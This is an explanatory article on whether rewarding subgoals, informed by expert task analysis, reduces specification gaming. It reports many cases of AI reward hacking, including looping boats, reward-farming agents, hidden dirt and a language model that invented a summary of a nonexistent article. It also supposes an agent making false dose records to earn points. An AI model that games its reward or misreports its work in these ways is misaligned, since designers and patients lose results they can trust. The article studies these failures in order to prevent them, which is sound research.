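# Does rewarding subgoals instead of outcomes reduce specification gaming?

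## What is specification gaming, and what does it mean to reward subgoals?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies a task's stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. It occurs in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and in language models trained this way. One proposed remedy is to score the parts of a task as well as its result, and to ask people who are good at the task what those parts are. There are several ways to score the parts, and they fail in different ways.

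### Rewards, policies and loopholes

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or a robot) receives a number, the reward, after each action. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total. Anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the reward function has no influence on which policy is optimal.

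*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specification gaming using two reward functions, a true one and a proxy. The true reward function represents the designer's preferences between outcomes. Those preferences are usually too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises the proxy, which only approximates the true reward. A policy that games the specification scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

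*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of this behavior. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. A better algorithm can therefore produce a worse result, because it finds loopholes that a weaker one misses.

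Language models do this too. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. They built eight settings in which models could game the specification. In one, a model has to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the model is told in the prompt that the checking code only loosely tests format and completeness. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of a nonexistent article there. Every frontier model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

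The first of those two conditions is a reason to involve experts, because only someone who knows what the task is for can tell whether anybody intended an action. A computer can check whether the action scores highly.

### Two ways to reward a tidy room

Suppose a robot has an hour to put a dozen toys from the floor into a box. The designer could use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as 10 points if a camera shows a clear floor at the end. Or the designer could add a subgoal reward, which the robot earns by reaching an intermediate state, completing a subtask or meeting one of several criteria. For example, the robot might get 1 point each time it puts a toy in the box.

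The robot can game both rewards. Under the outcome reward alone, it can push everything under the sofa and collect its 10 points. With the extra point per toy, a robot that spends an hour putting away all twelve toys earns 12 + 10 = 22 points. One that takes the same toy out and puts it back a hundred times earns 100 and leaves the other eleven on the floor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes both failures with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing any mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for cleaning them up.

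Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, turned the story into an experiment. The agent moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the agent gets no reward for putting it there. After 500 practice runs, the agent had learned to use the rug. It scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and delivered no dirt to the bin.

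A hand-written policy that always delivers the dirt averaged 23.9 on the same sensor across 20 layouts, and one that always covers it scored 24.0, so the reward did not favour delivering dirt over covering it. The environment has a second loophole. The sensor score rises as soon as the agent picks dirt up, which makes picking up a subgoal with its own reward, and an agent can collect that reward without ever going to the bin.

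### Three arrangements under one name

The point per toy is a *bonus for an intermediate state*, which is what most robotics papers mean by a subgoal reward. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a small model to do household tasks in simulation from images and written instructions. Its reward at each turn is the sum of a term for success, a term for subgoals, and a term that encourages or penalises particular behaviour, such as trying to pick up an object with a full hand. The agent earns each subgoal bonus only the first time. That rule would stop the robot with the toy box from earning points repeatedly from one toy, since it could earn at most 12 points from the box. The rule doesn't fix a poor test of whether the agent has reached a subgoal. In the paper's manipulation tasks, the test is whether the gripper has come within a set distance of the right object, so a clumsy swipe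 would pass.

With *ordered subtasks*, by contrast, the designer describes stages and the conditions for moving between them, and may attach no reward to the stages themselves. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent fetching coffee for an office. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that tracks the agent's progress. The agent moves to the next stage when it gets the coffee, but earns a reward of 1 only when it delivers it. If it steps on one of the building's decorations along the way, the episode ends with no reward. The agent can use this structure to learn faster, but it can't earn reward just by collecting coffee.

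Only some subtasks have to be done in a particular order. In the tidying example, toys and books can be put away in either order, but vacuuming has to wait for both. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a language model to write reward machines from plain-language task descriptions. It explicitly instructs the model to keep independent subgoals in separate machines and combine them only when one stage must follow another or a constraint must hold throughout.

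A *list of criteria* has no stages, and all the criteria apply to one finished piece of work. For a cleaning task, the criteria might be that the floor is clear, nothing is broken, and nobody's belongings have been thrown away. For language models, such a list is called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which another language model judges each criterion and the training program combines the judgements into one number.

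In practice, systems combine these arrangements. *RDA* (2026) has a language model list the subtasks of a robot task in logical order, then use the list to write a reward function. The function is a weighted sum of components, with a large one-time bonus for success. The order guides the model as it writes the function, but a plain sum does not enforce it. Saying that a system "rewards subgoals" therefore leaves open whether reaching a subgoal earns any reward, whether it can earn that reward more than once, and whether subgoals must be reached in order.

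### The case for decomposition

Rewarding only an outcome doesn't constrain how an agent reaches it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also have to think of every other kind of damage, such as the shorted electrical sockets and damaged walls they mention. A professional mover has already dealt with many of these problems, so asking one to describe the job step by step can help the designer write down more of the intent before training starts.

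The other argument is that subgoal rewards give an agent something to learn from sooner. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent cannot update its policy until it happens on a reward, so until then it keeps acting at random. For long tasks this can take practically forever. Suppose an agent has six possible actions at each step and the task needs one exact sequence of ten. Acting at random, the agent finds the sequence about once in 60 million attempts. If the designer adds a reward after the fifth correct action, the agent finds the first half about once in 7,800 attempts and, having learned it, needs roughly as many again to find the second half. Real tasks are more forgiving, because many sequences work, but they are often longer. Chen and colleagues give 20 or more steps as typical for their household tasks.

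Sparse reward also affects which solution an agent finds first. In Osei's grid, an agent standing on dirt can cover it with a single action, but honest disposal requires picking up the dirt, finding the bin and dropping it there. Random exploration therefore reaches the rug long before the bin. When Osei penalised both loopholes, the agent still needed recorded examples of honest cleaning to practise on, and these made up half of every training batch. It then stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units, with the same sensor score of 23 as before. This result comes from one agent on one fixed layout, so it is weak evidence that the fix would work elsewhere, but it does show that removing the incentive to cheat was not enough to get this agent to find the honest route.

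### The case against

Every subgoal reward is another proxy, and an agent can maximise it without achieving the intended outcome. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach, having noticed that the office gets cleaner when the robot uses more. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a good measure of cleaning until it became a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. A real agent did something similar in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a case Krakovna and colleagues discuss. The designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, to guide the boat to the finish, but the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks.

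Even a small bonus can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example that has three states. In the first state, the agent mostly waits and gets a reward of 0. Sometimes it moves from there to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point at each moment. From the stepping stone it can move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the first state, or it can stay where it is indefinitely.

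Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the waiting state. Always heading for the goal then earns an average of about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads to the goal. Staying there forever earns 5 points per step, while continuing to the goal earns an average of about 1.03. The optimal policy for this reward function is therefore to stay at the stepping stone, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

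The example depends on the agent being able to reach the goal only rarely but occupy the stepping stone as often as it likes. Many real jobs are similar, because finishing the job usually ends the chance to earn more reward from it. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for compulsive handwashing whose reward includes credit for each short spell of abstaining. A cured patient stops coming, so a long series of short spells earns more reward than a cure.

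In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) object to added rewards of this sort because they encode people's beliefs about how to do a task, when the designer should be specifying the result. Shi and Knox take each stated objective and repeatedly ask why it matters until they reach a fundamental one, whereas decomposition breaks a goal into steps for reaching it. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". A car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take an hour's detour on empty roads, which a car rewarded for a short trip would not do.

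Shi and Knox still recommend breaking a fundamental objective into more concrete sub-objectives when it has no measurable proxy but they do. If the proxies can be gamed, they recommend using several different ones, so that the agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, but cautioned that some bad behaviour might score well on all the measures.

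Whether added subgoals open or close loopholes depends largely on how the designer combines the rewards. If the rewards are summed, the agent can exploit one subgoal and ignore the rest. If the agent earns nothing until every condition holds, it has to satisfy or exploit every one. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. An upside-down block would earn nothing if all three criteria had to hold, but it would still earn points for height if they were summed. However, requiring every criterion makes reward rare again, and the designer can still forget one.

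### Faster learning and clearer intent

Arguments about subgoal rewards often conflate whether the rewards help an agent learn faster with whether they better convey what the designer wants. *Tiered Reward* (2022) names both specification and fast learning in its subtitle but ranks specification higher, stating that the most important property of a reward function is that it guarantees the adoption of a desired policy.

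A reward can speed up learning or convey the designer's intent without doing both. Osei gave the cleaning agent extra reward for moving closer to dirt, because otherwise it would have taken too long to find any reward at all. This was potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it could not add any information about intent. The agent that learned to hide dirt under rugs had this extra reward, which only helped it reach the dirt sooner. The rule about decorations in Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task conveys something the designer cares about but, if anything, slows learning, since more episodes end with no reward.

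Most experiments with subgoal rewards measure the first thing. Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised their model's success rate on a benchmark of household tasks from 56.0% to 65.2%. Subgoal bonuses were one of several components of that training stage, and the simulator's own condition for each task defined success. If that condition had a loophole, an agent that learned faster would only find it sooner. An experimenter testing whether subgoals reduce specification gaming also needs a measure of what the designer wanted that is not part of the training reward, like the count of dirt in Osei's bin.

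## How do human factors researchers find out how experts structure a task?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, tools and procedures. Its researchers break expert tasks into parts to write training courses, design control rooms and predict mistakes. In hierarchical task analysis, they describe a task as a tree of goals and subgoals, with plans that specify when people pursue each one. In cognitive task analysis, they use various interview and observation methods to find the judgements and knowledge behind expert performance. A designer could base an agent's subgoal rewards on either kind of analysis. Giving a hospital patient a prescribed drug is a good task to try this on, because researchers have analysed it step by step and recorded how doctors and nurses depart from the analysis.

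### A tree of goals

Early in the twentieth century, analysts studied work by listing and timing a worker's movements. That suited repetitive manual jobs, but by the 1950s automation was creating jobs in which people mostly monitored complex machinery. John Annett and K. D. Duncan developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the method starts from goals because people doing a complex task reach the same goal in different ways depending on the circumstances. A list of their actions can therefore mislead anyone who doesn't know what the actions are for.

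Annett advises stating each goal as a state of affairs that someone can check. "The patient has swallowed the tablet" is better than "give the patient the tablet", because a nurse could do the second by leaving the tablet on the bedside table. For each goal, the analyst asks what objective evidence would show that someone has attained it, and what would follow if they failed. A reward designer needs the first answer to decide when to give the reward, and the second to help decide how large it should be.

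An analyst can break a goal down into criteria or stages, depending on the goal. Some goals combine several criteria, such as arriving at a destination with little effort and no injury, while others are reached in stages. In a reward, the criteria would become something like a rubric, and the stages would become ordered subtasks or bonuses for intermediate states.

The analyst first decides what the analysis is for and gets the people with a stake in the task, such as managers, instructors and operators, to agree on the task's goals. If they can't state those goals in checkable terms, Annett concludes that they are unclear about the system's purpose. The analyst then collects information from interviews, observation, manuals and accident records, drafts the tree, and asks the same people to correct it. Annett recommends several rounds of this, because people who see their task laid out often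 realise that events don't always follow the standard course. Finally, the analyst identifies the operations most likely to cause serious failure, proposes remedies, and tests them if possible.

Annett admits that analysts rarely if ever report the results of those tests, so there is little direct evidence that the trees are valid. The method is also harder than it looks. In one experiment Annett describes, students trained in the method still struggled to build an adequate hierarchy for painting a door or making a cup of tea.

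The ergonomist Neville Stanton and his co-workers did much of the later development. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) describes how the method spread from training to designing interfaces, dividing work between people and machines, and predicting errors.

### The drug-giving tree

Lane, who trained as a hospital pharmacy technician, drew up a tree for giving a drug on a ward, and two nurses, a hospital risk manager and two patient safety experts reviewed it. The analysis assumes that someone has already written the order for the drug and that the ward has it in stock. The upper levels of the tree are:

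- 0: Administer the drug to the patient
  - 1: Check the patient's chart
    - 1.1: Find the chart
    - 1.2: Read the chart (drug name, dose, form, strength, route and start date)
  - 2: Acquire the medication
  - 3: Administer the drug to the patient
  - 4: Record the dose given

Below 1.1, the tree has a further level listing places to look for the chart, starting with the area around the bed.

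Lane, Stanton and Harrison (2006), in *Applying hierarchical task analysis to medication administration errors*, used the analysis to predict where nurses would go wrong. For each step at the bottom of the tree, the analyst goes through a standard list of ways to fail, such as omitting a check or doing the right thing to the wrong object. The analyst then notes the likely consequence and whether the nurse could recover at a later step. A reward designer could search a tree for loopholes similarly, but would need to add to the list, because it covers slips and omissions by people who are trying to do the job.

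### Plans

The numbers in the tree label the operations in the order the analyst describes them, which can differ from the order in which people do them. In an analysis of a supermarket checkout that Annett reproduces, cleaning the conveyor belt is operation 4, listed after closing the till at the end of the shift, but the cashier does it whenever something spills. Each goal that has subgoals has its own plan, which gives the order and conditions for carrying them out.

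The most common kind of plan is a fixed sequence. Lane's plan for the top goal sets the order of the four subgoals, so the nurse reads the chart before fetching the drug. Another kind is a selective rule, where the next step depends on the circumstances. For example, a nurse who finds that the patient is allergic to the drug should call the prescriber instead of giving it. A third kind requires people to do two things at once, such as injecting a drug slowly while watching the patient's breathing.

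Annett calls a goal active when someone is currently pursuing it and latent when they might pursue it under other conditions. In a fixed sequence, achieving one subgoal makes the next one active. Under a selective rule, only the subgoals on the chosen branch become active. In *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) therefore treat the conditions for starting, ordering and ending subgoals as central to the method, along with the subgoals.

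### When to stop subdividing

An analyst could keep subdividing a task indefinitely, down to how the nurse's fingers grip the syringe. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when *p* × *c* is acceptably low, where *p* is the probability of failing at the operation and *c* measures how serious the consequences would be. Suppose nurses mislay a chart once in 20 doses, with consequences rated at 1, and set an infusion pump wrongly once in 200 doses, with consequences rated at 1,000. The products are 0.05 and 5. An analyst who accepts anything below 0.1 would break down setting the pump further but not finding the chart, even though nurses make mistakes with the pump much less often.

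Studies of medication errors show why the extra detail can be worth having. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, adapted the ward analysis to emergency care for children. They filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses treating a mannequin and coded each departure from the tree. The teams departed from it 42 times at a single operation, looking up how to prepare and give an injected drug, and 19 of those departures led directly to a medication error, more than at any other operation.

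In *Use of Pediatric Injectable Medicines Guidelines and Associated Medication Administration Errors*, Jones, Clarke and colleagues (2021) then gave that one operation its own tree, which separated finding the right page of the online drug guide from reading it. About 70% of the departures occurred while the nurses were finding the page, a pattern the original tree was too coarse to show. Some nurses had opened the adult guide for a child, and the browser's back button then returned them to the adult menu when they looked up the next drug.

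A reward designer needs to change the stopping rule before using it, because *p* describes people. Annett notes that an analysis for training complete novices may need much more detail than one for experienced operators, and an agent at the start of training knows less than any novice. The agent's probability of failure also changes as it learns. A nurse who forgets to check a patient's identity band once in 1,000 doses will probably keep forgetting at about that rate. If an agent can finish sooner by skipping the check, and loses no reward by doing so, training will push its probability of skipping towards 1. The product of *p* and *c*, which looked negligible for nurses, then becomes roughly equal to *c*. The designer therefore has to keep subdividing wherever failure would have serious consequences, however reliable people are at that step.

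### From the tree to a reward function

The simplest way to turn the tree into subgoal rewards is to give an agent 1 point for each numbered operation. Suppose the chart also records allergies, and the designer adds an operation 5, calling the prescriber, which earns 1 point too. The full plan starts with operation 1. If the patient is not allergic to the drug, the agent then does 2, 3 and 4 in order and stops. Otherwise, it does 5 and stops.

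A designer who keeps the subgoals but drops the plan awards each point whenever the agent completes the operation. A designer who keeps the plan awards a point only if the subgoal is active at the time, and ends the episode as soon as the agent does an operation that is not. The two reward functions give these totals:

| What the agent does | Subgoals only | Subgoals and plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| No allergy: reads the chart, fetches the drug, gives it, records it | 4 | 4 |
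| No allergy: fetches, gives and records the drug, then reads the chart | 4 | 0 |
| No allergy: does all four operations twice, giving a double dose | 8 | 4 |
| Allergy: reads the chart and calls the prescriber | 2 | 2 |
| Allergy: reads the chart, fetches, gives and records the drug, then calls the prescriber | 5 | 1 |

Without the plan, the agent gains nothing by reading the chart before it gives the drug. It can do the four operations in 24 orders and earn 4 points for each, although only one order follows the plan. It also earns more for giving the drug to an allergic patient than for withholding it, because both branches of the rule carry rewards and it can collect them all. Chen and colleagues' rule of awarding each bonus only once would cut the reward for a double dose from 8 points to 4, but would not change the totals for reading the chart last or ignoring the allergy. With the plan,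 the reward function works like the reward machine in Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task, except that intermediate stages also earn points.

In Appelbaum and colleagues' simulations, one team broke a condition of this kind by giving thiopentone, a powerful anaesthetic, before the doctors were ready to manage the child's airway and breathing. Only the timing was wrong. A panel of clinicians rated the error 8.2 out of 10 for severity, the third most serious of the 52 medication errors in the study. An agent rewarded for choosing the right drug, preparing the right dose and injecting it would have earned full points while making the same error.

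Keeping the plans doesn't help if the test for a subgoal is weak. When the nurses double-checked their work, 29 errors from earlier steps could still have been corrected, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but missed the error. Those checks would still have earned a reward for "two nurses have checked the dose". A step can also be done correctly and still carry an earlier mistake forward. In one case, accurately following the adult guide contributed to a child receiving phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, at four times the recommended rate.

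The simulations also give a reason not to reward every step equally. The teams departed from the tree 884 times over 180 doses, or about five times per dose, and 80% of these departures contributed to no error. None of the 231 departures in labelling syringes led directly to an error, but seven of the nine in programming the infusion pump did. If both steps carried 1 point, an agent would gain as much from a complete label as from a correctly set pump. The consequences of failure, which the analyst has to estimate anyway for the stopping rule, would be a better guide to the size of each reward. However, the clinicians' many harmless departures suggest that a reward for following the whole tree would penalise much acceptable practice.

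### Asking experts about their judgements

A plan contains only the conditions that someone thought to mention, and written procedures leave many out. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable, but nobody would have put it in a formal operating procedure.

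Cognitive task analysis is meant to bring out this kind of knowledge. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) recommend it in *Cognitive Task Analysis* for work in which experts make difficult decisions under uncertainty, such as allocating intensive-care beds. An observer can see which patient gets the bed, but has to ask the decision-maker which cues and past experience led to that choice.

The full methods demand a lot of time and training. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, developed a shorter version for people who design courses for the US Navy. It consists of three interviews:

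- *Task diagram.* The expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which of them require cognitive skill. The limit keeps the interview from getting lost in detail, and the answers show where to spend the remaining time.
- *Knowledge audit.* The interviewer goes through aspects of expertise such as noticing subtle cues, predicting how a situation will develop, improvising, and recognising when equipment is misleading. For each one, the expert gives a real example, the cues and strategies involved, and the reason a novice would find it difficult.
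- *Simulation interview.* The expert works through a challenging scenario, on paper if necessary, and identifies the main decisions in it. For each decision, the interviewer asks how the expert sees the situation, what they would do, which cues matter, and what mistakes a less experienced person might make.

Militello and colleagues tried the interviews on firefighters. In the knowledge audit, one fire commander described an explosion in a row of offices. A novice would start searching at the source of the explosion, but the commander would search the offices first, because people were more likely to be there. Another example was that rescuers need to stop and hold their breath to hear a victim breathing. A tree with a single operation called "search the building" would miss both the search order and the pause to listen. After the interviews, the analyst puts the answers in a table that lists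 the hardest parts of the task, why they are hard, the common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use.

In the drug-giving example, a nurse might draw a task diagram much like Lane's four subgoals and mark the third, administering the drug, as the one that takes judgement. In the knowledge audit, the researcher might ask about a time when something seemed wrong, and the nurse might recall holding back a blood-pressure tablet because the patient looked faint, even though the chart showed the dose was due. In the simulation interview, the researcher could then present a patient with borderline blood pressure and ask what would change the nurse's mind. The designer would then have a new condition for the plan, such as "if the patient is faint, measure the blood pressure before giving the tablet". An agent trained on the original tree would have lost points for holding the tablet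 back.

Militello and colleagues point out that using the same scenario with several experts can also reveal situations in which more than one action is acceptable. A designer who interviewed only one nurse might reward that nurse's habit and penalise an equally good alternative.

In Militello and colleagues' evaluation, graduate students who had learned the interviews in a workshop consistently drew out knowledge that came from experience, and wrote accurate training materials from it. This is encouraging, but people can use common sense to fill gaps in training materials, whereas an agent may exploit gaps in a reward function. How much experts leave out even in a good interview is a separate problem.

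The *critical decision method* uses a real incident instead of an invented scenario. In the short form that Hoffman provides, the expert recounts their most recent case and the interviewer arranges it on a timeline, which the expert corrects. They then discuss each entry in turn, covering what information the expert used, where it came from, and how the case compared with typical ones. A nurse's account of a dose that nearly went wrong could reveal conditions that are missing from a description of an ordinary round.

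*Goal-directed task analysis*, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, concentrates on what people need to know. The analyst lists the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires, and pays little attention to the order of events. To decide whether a dose is safe now, a nurse might need the time of the last dose, the patient's other drugs and a recent blood test. A reward designer can use such a list to see what the agent must be able to observe. If the agent can't see the blood test, no reward scheme will teach it to use the result.

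### Mapping constraints instead of steps

*Cognitive work analysis* grew out of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's research on control rooms, and Kim Vicente set it out in a 1999 book. Analysts map the purposes of the work, the resources available and the limits that any acceptable way of working must stay within, rather than the steps of a task, so that people can work out their own approach when something unexpected happens. According to Hoffman, analysts rely heavily on documents for the mapping, then interview experts to confirm and refine it.

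For the drug-giving task, the map would include the maximum dose in 24 hours, the shortest safe interval between doses, the drugs the patient must not take together, and the rule that every dose must be recorded. A nurse could fetch the drug before reading the chart, or prepare drugs for two patients on one trip, as long as the nurse broke none of these limits. Lane's sequence would rule out fetching the drug before reading the chart, although this does no harm if the nurse reads the chart before giving the drug.

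A reward function built on constraints would penalise an agent for breaking a limit, or end the episode, and would not reward intermediate steps. This largely avoids Shi and Knox's objection that subgoal rewards encode people's beliefs about how to do a task. But an agent that never gives any drugs satisfies every limit on doses, so the designer still needs an outcome reward. The agent also gets no help in finding that reward, and any limit missing from the map is a possible loophole. A designer could use constraints for what must never happen and a fixed order of steps only where the order affects safety.

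### Task analysis for robots

In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, Leahy and Siu (2024) adapt the three applied interviews to the design of robots and other autonomous systems, and call the result robot task analysis. They are concerned that people rely on shared expectations when they give each other instructions. Someone sent to fetch an object from a room with a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told to, but a designer has to make that requirement explicit for a robot.

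Interviewers first ask experts about the task, including its physical and sensory aspects, which people usually take for granted when they instruct each other. The designers then collect the expectations of everyone with a stake in the robot, propose a technical solution, and compare the two in an *expectations matrix*. Each row is something people expect, and each column is a part of the robot, such as the motion planner or the system for communicating with people. In each cell, the designers consider whether the expectation affects that part. Leahy and Siu give a partial matrix for a self-driving car, in which people expect others to look at whatever they are dealing with, so the car may need a way to signal to a pedestrian that it has detected them.

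For a robot that gives patients drugs, one row might be the expectation that people don't record things they haven't done. Where that row meets the column for record-keeping, the designers would see that the robot must not record a dose until the patient has taken it. Nurses probably wouldn't mention this in an interview because it is obvious to them. But if an agent earns a point for operation 4, the easiest way to get that point is to make a false record.

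The matrix is a tool for finding requirements, and Leahy and Siu don't turn it into a reward function. They expect it to reduce the number of design cycles and make users less likely to reject the robot, but they leave validating it to future work.

Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction*, turned a task analysis into a working program. They filmed two pharmacists, each serving three people who played customers in need of emergency contraception. They organized what they saw into a tree of goals and subgoals, which became states in a conversational robot's program. After greeting a customer, for instance, the robot moves to the state in which it finds out what the customer needs. The tree gave the team a clear blueprint, but they found that plans become cumbersome when people act in parallel or when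 later actions depend on earlier ones. Dependencies between earlier and later actions kept the agent in the drug-giving example from earning points for harming an allergic patient. The robot follows its states by rule and doesn't learn from a reward, so the project could not show whether the tree would have prevented specification gaming.

To test directly whether expert decomposition reduces specification gaming, researchers would use one of these methods to learn how experts structure a task, then build a reward function from that structure. They would train one agent on that reward and an identical agent on an outcome reward, and compare how often each games its specification, using a measure that is not part of either reward. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from the mathematics of subgoal rewards and from experiments whose subgoals did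 not come from a formal task analysis.

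## When does rewarding subgoals change what an agent should do?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On a circle with a 50-metre radius, half of each lap takes the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal and earns reward, while the other half takes it back without a penalty.

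Researchers call extra rewards that guide learning *shaping rewards*, and they tell many stories of agents exploiting them. In one often repeated anecdote, a soccer robot received a reward for touching the ball, because a team needs possession to score. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The best-documented case is the boat in the game CoastRunners that circled instead of finishing the race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that their reward was the game's own score, which gives no points for progress around the course. The boat stayed in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

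*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II for training teams of agents. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields, but some units' shields recharge. The agents could have destroyed these units, but they let the shields recharge and then damaged them again.

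Another case is NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Agents win too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

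All these agents could earn points for the same kind of progress over and over without getting any nearer to finishing the task.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this problem. They proved that a designer can add any reward of the following form without changing the optimal policy:

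F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters. Φ (phi) is the potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. If γ is 1, there is no discounting and the extra reward is the change in potential, so the extra rewards add up to zero whenever the agent returns to the state it started from.

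To see why this leaves the optimal policy alone, add up the extra reward along any path the agent might take through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term on each line cancels the negative term on the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

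In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) presents a proof of the theorem that considers one state at a time. The optimal policy picks the action with the highest value in each state, where an action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Adding the shaping reward lowers the value of every action in state s by the same number, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same. It also lowers the value of every policy in that state by Φ(s), so a policy that was nearly optimal before the change is still nearly optimal after it.

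Klassen illustrates the difference between a naive bonus and a potential with a bicycle on a line of four positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move, except the move from the fourth position to the goal, which earns 100. Rewards are not discounted. A designer who wants the bicycle to learn faster might add 3 points for each move to the right along the line. A move to the right then earns 2 points and a move to the left still loses 1, so going right and then left earns a total of 1 point.

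To turn the bonus into a potential, the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A move to the right still earns 2 points, but a move to the left now costs 4, because the agent also gives back the 3 points it gained. The totals for three rides are:

| What the bicycle does | Original reward | Naive bonus | Potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rides straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
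| Goes right and left 100 times, then rides to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |
| Goes right and left 200 times and never reaches the goal | −400 | 200 | −400 |

With the naive bonus, the agent always does better by delaying the goal for one more round, whereas the potential adds 9 points to the original reward for every ride that ends at the goal, however long it takes.

The ride that never reaches the goal gains nothing, but this depends on how episodes end. Without discounting, the proof assumes that every episode eventually ends in the same final state, where the potential has one fixed value. If a time limit could stop the ride at the fourth position, the agent would keep 9 points for getting that far. To preserve the guarantee, the designer has to give the potential the same value, usually zero, at every ending, including failures and timeouts.

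The same change would fix Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example, in which an agent earned 5 points for every moment it spent at a stage on the way to the goal and so never left. If the stepping stone had a potential of 5 instead, the agent would gain 5 points when it arrived, lose 5 when it left, and earn nothing extra for staying.

Subgoals fit easily into this scheme. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, a grid where the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a final square. The potential is −(5 − k − 0.5)/5 × t, where k is the number of flags picked up and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the final square directly. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, so the agent receives what looks like an ordinary bonus of 10 points per flag. The potential can depend only on the current state,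 so the state must include a count of the flags picked up.

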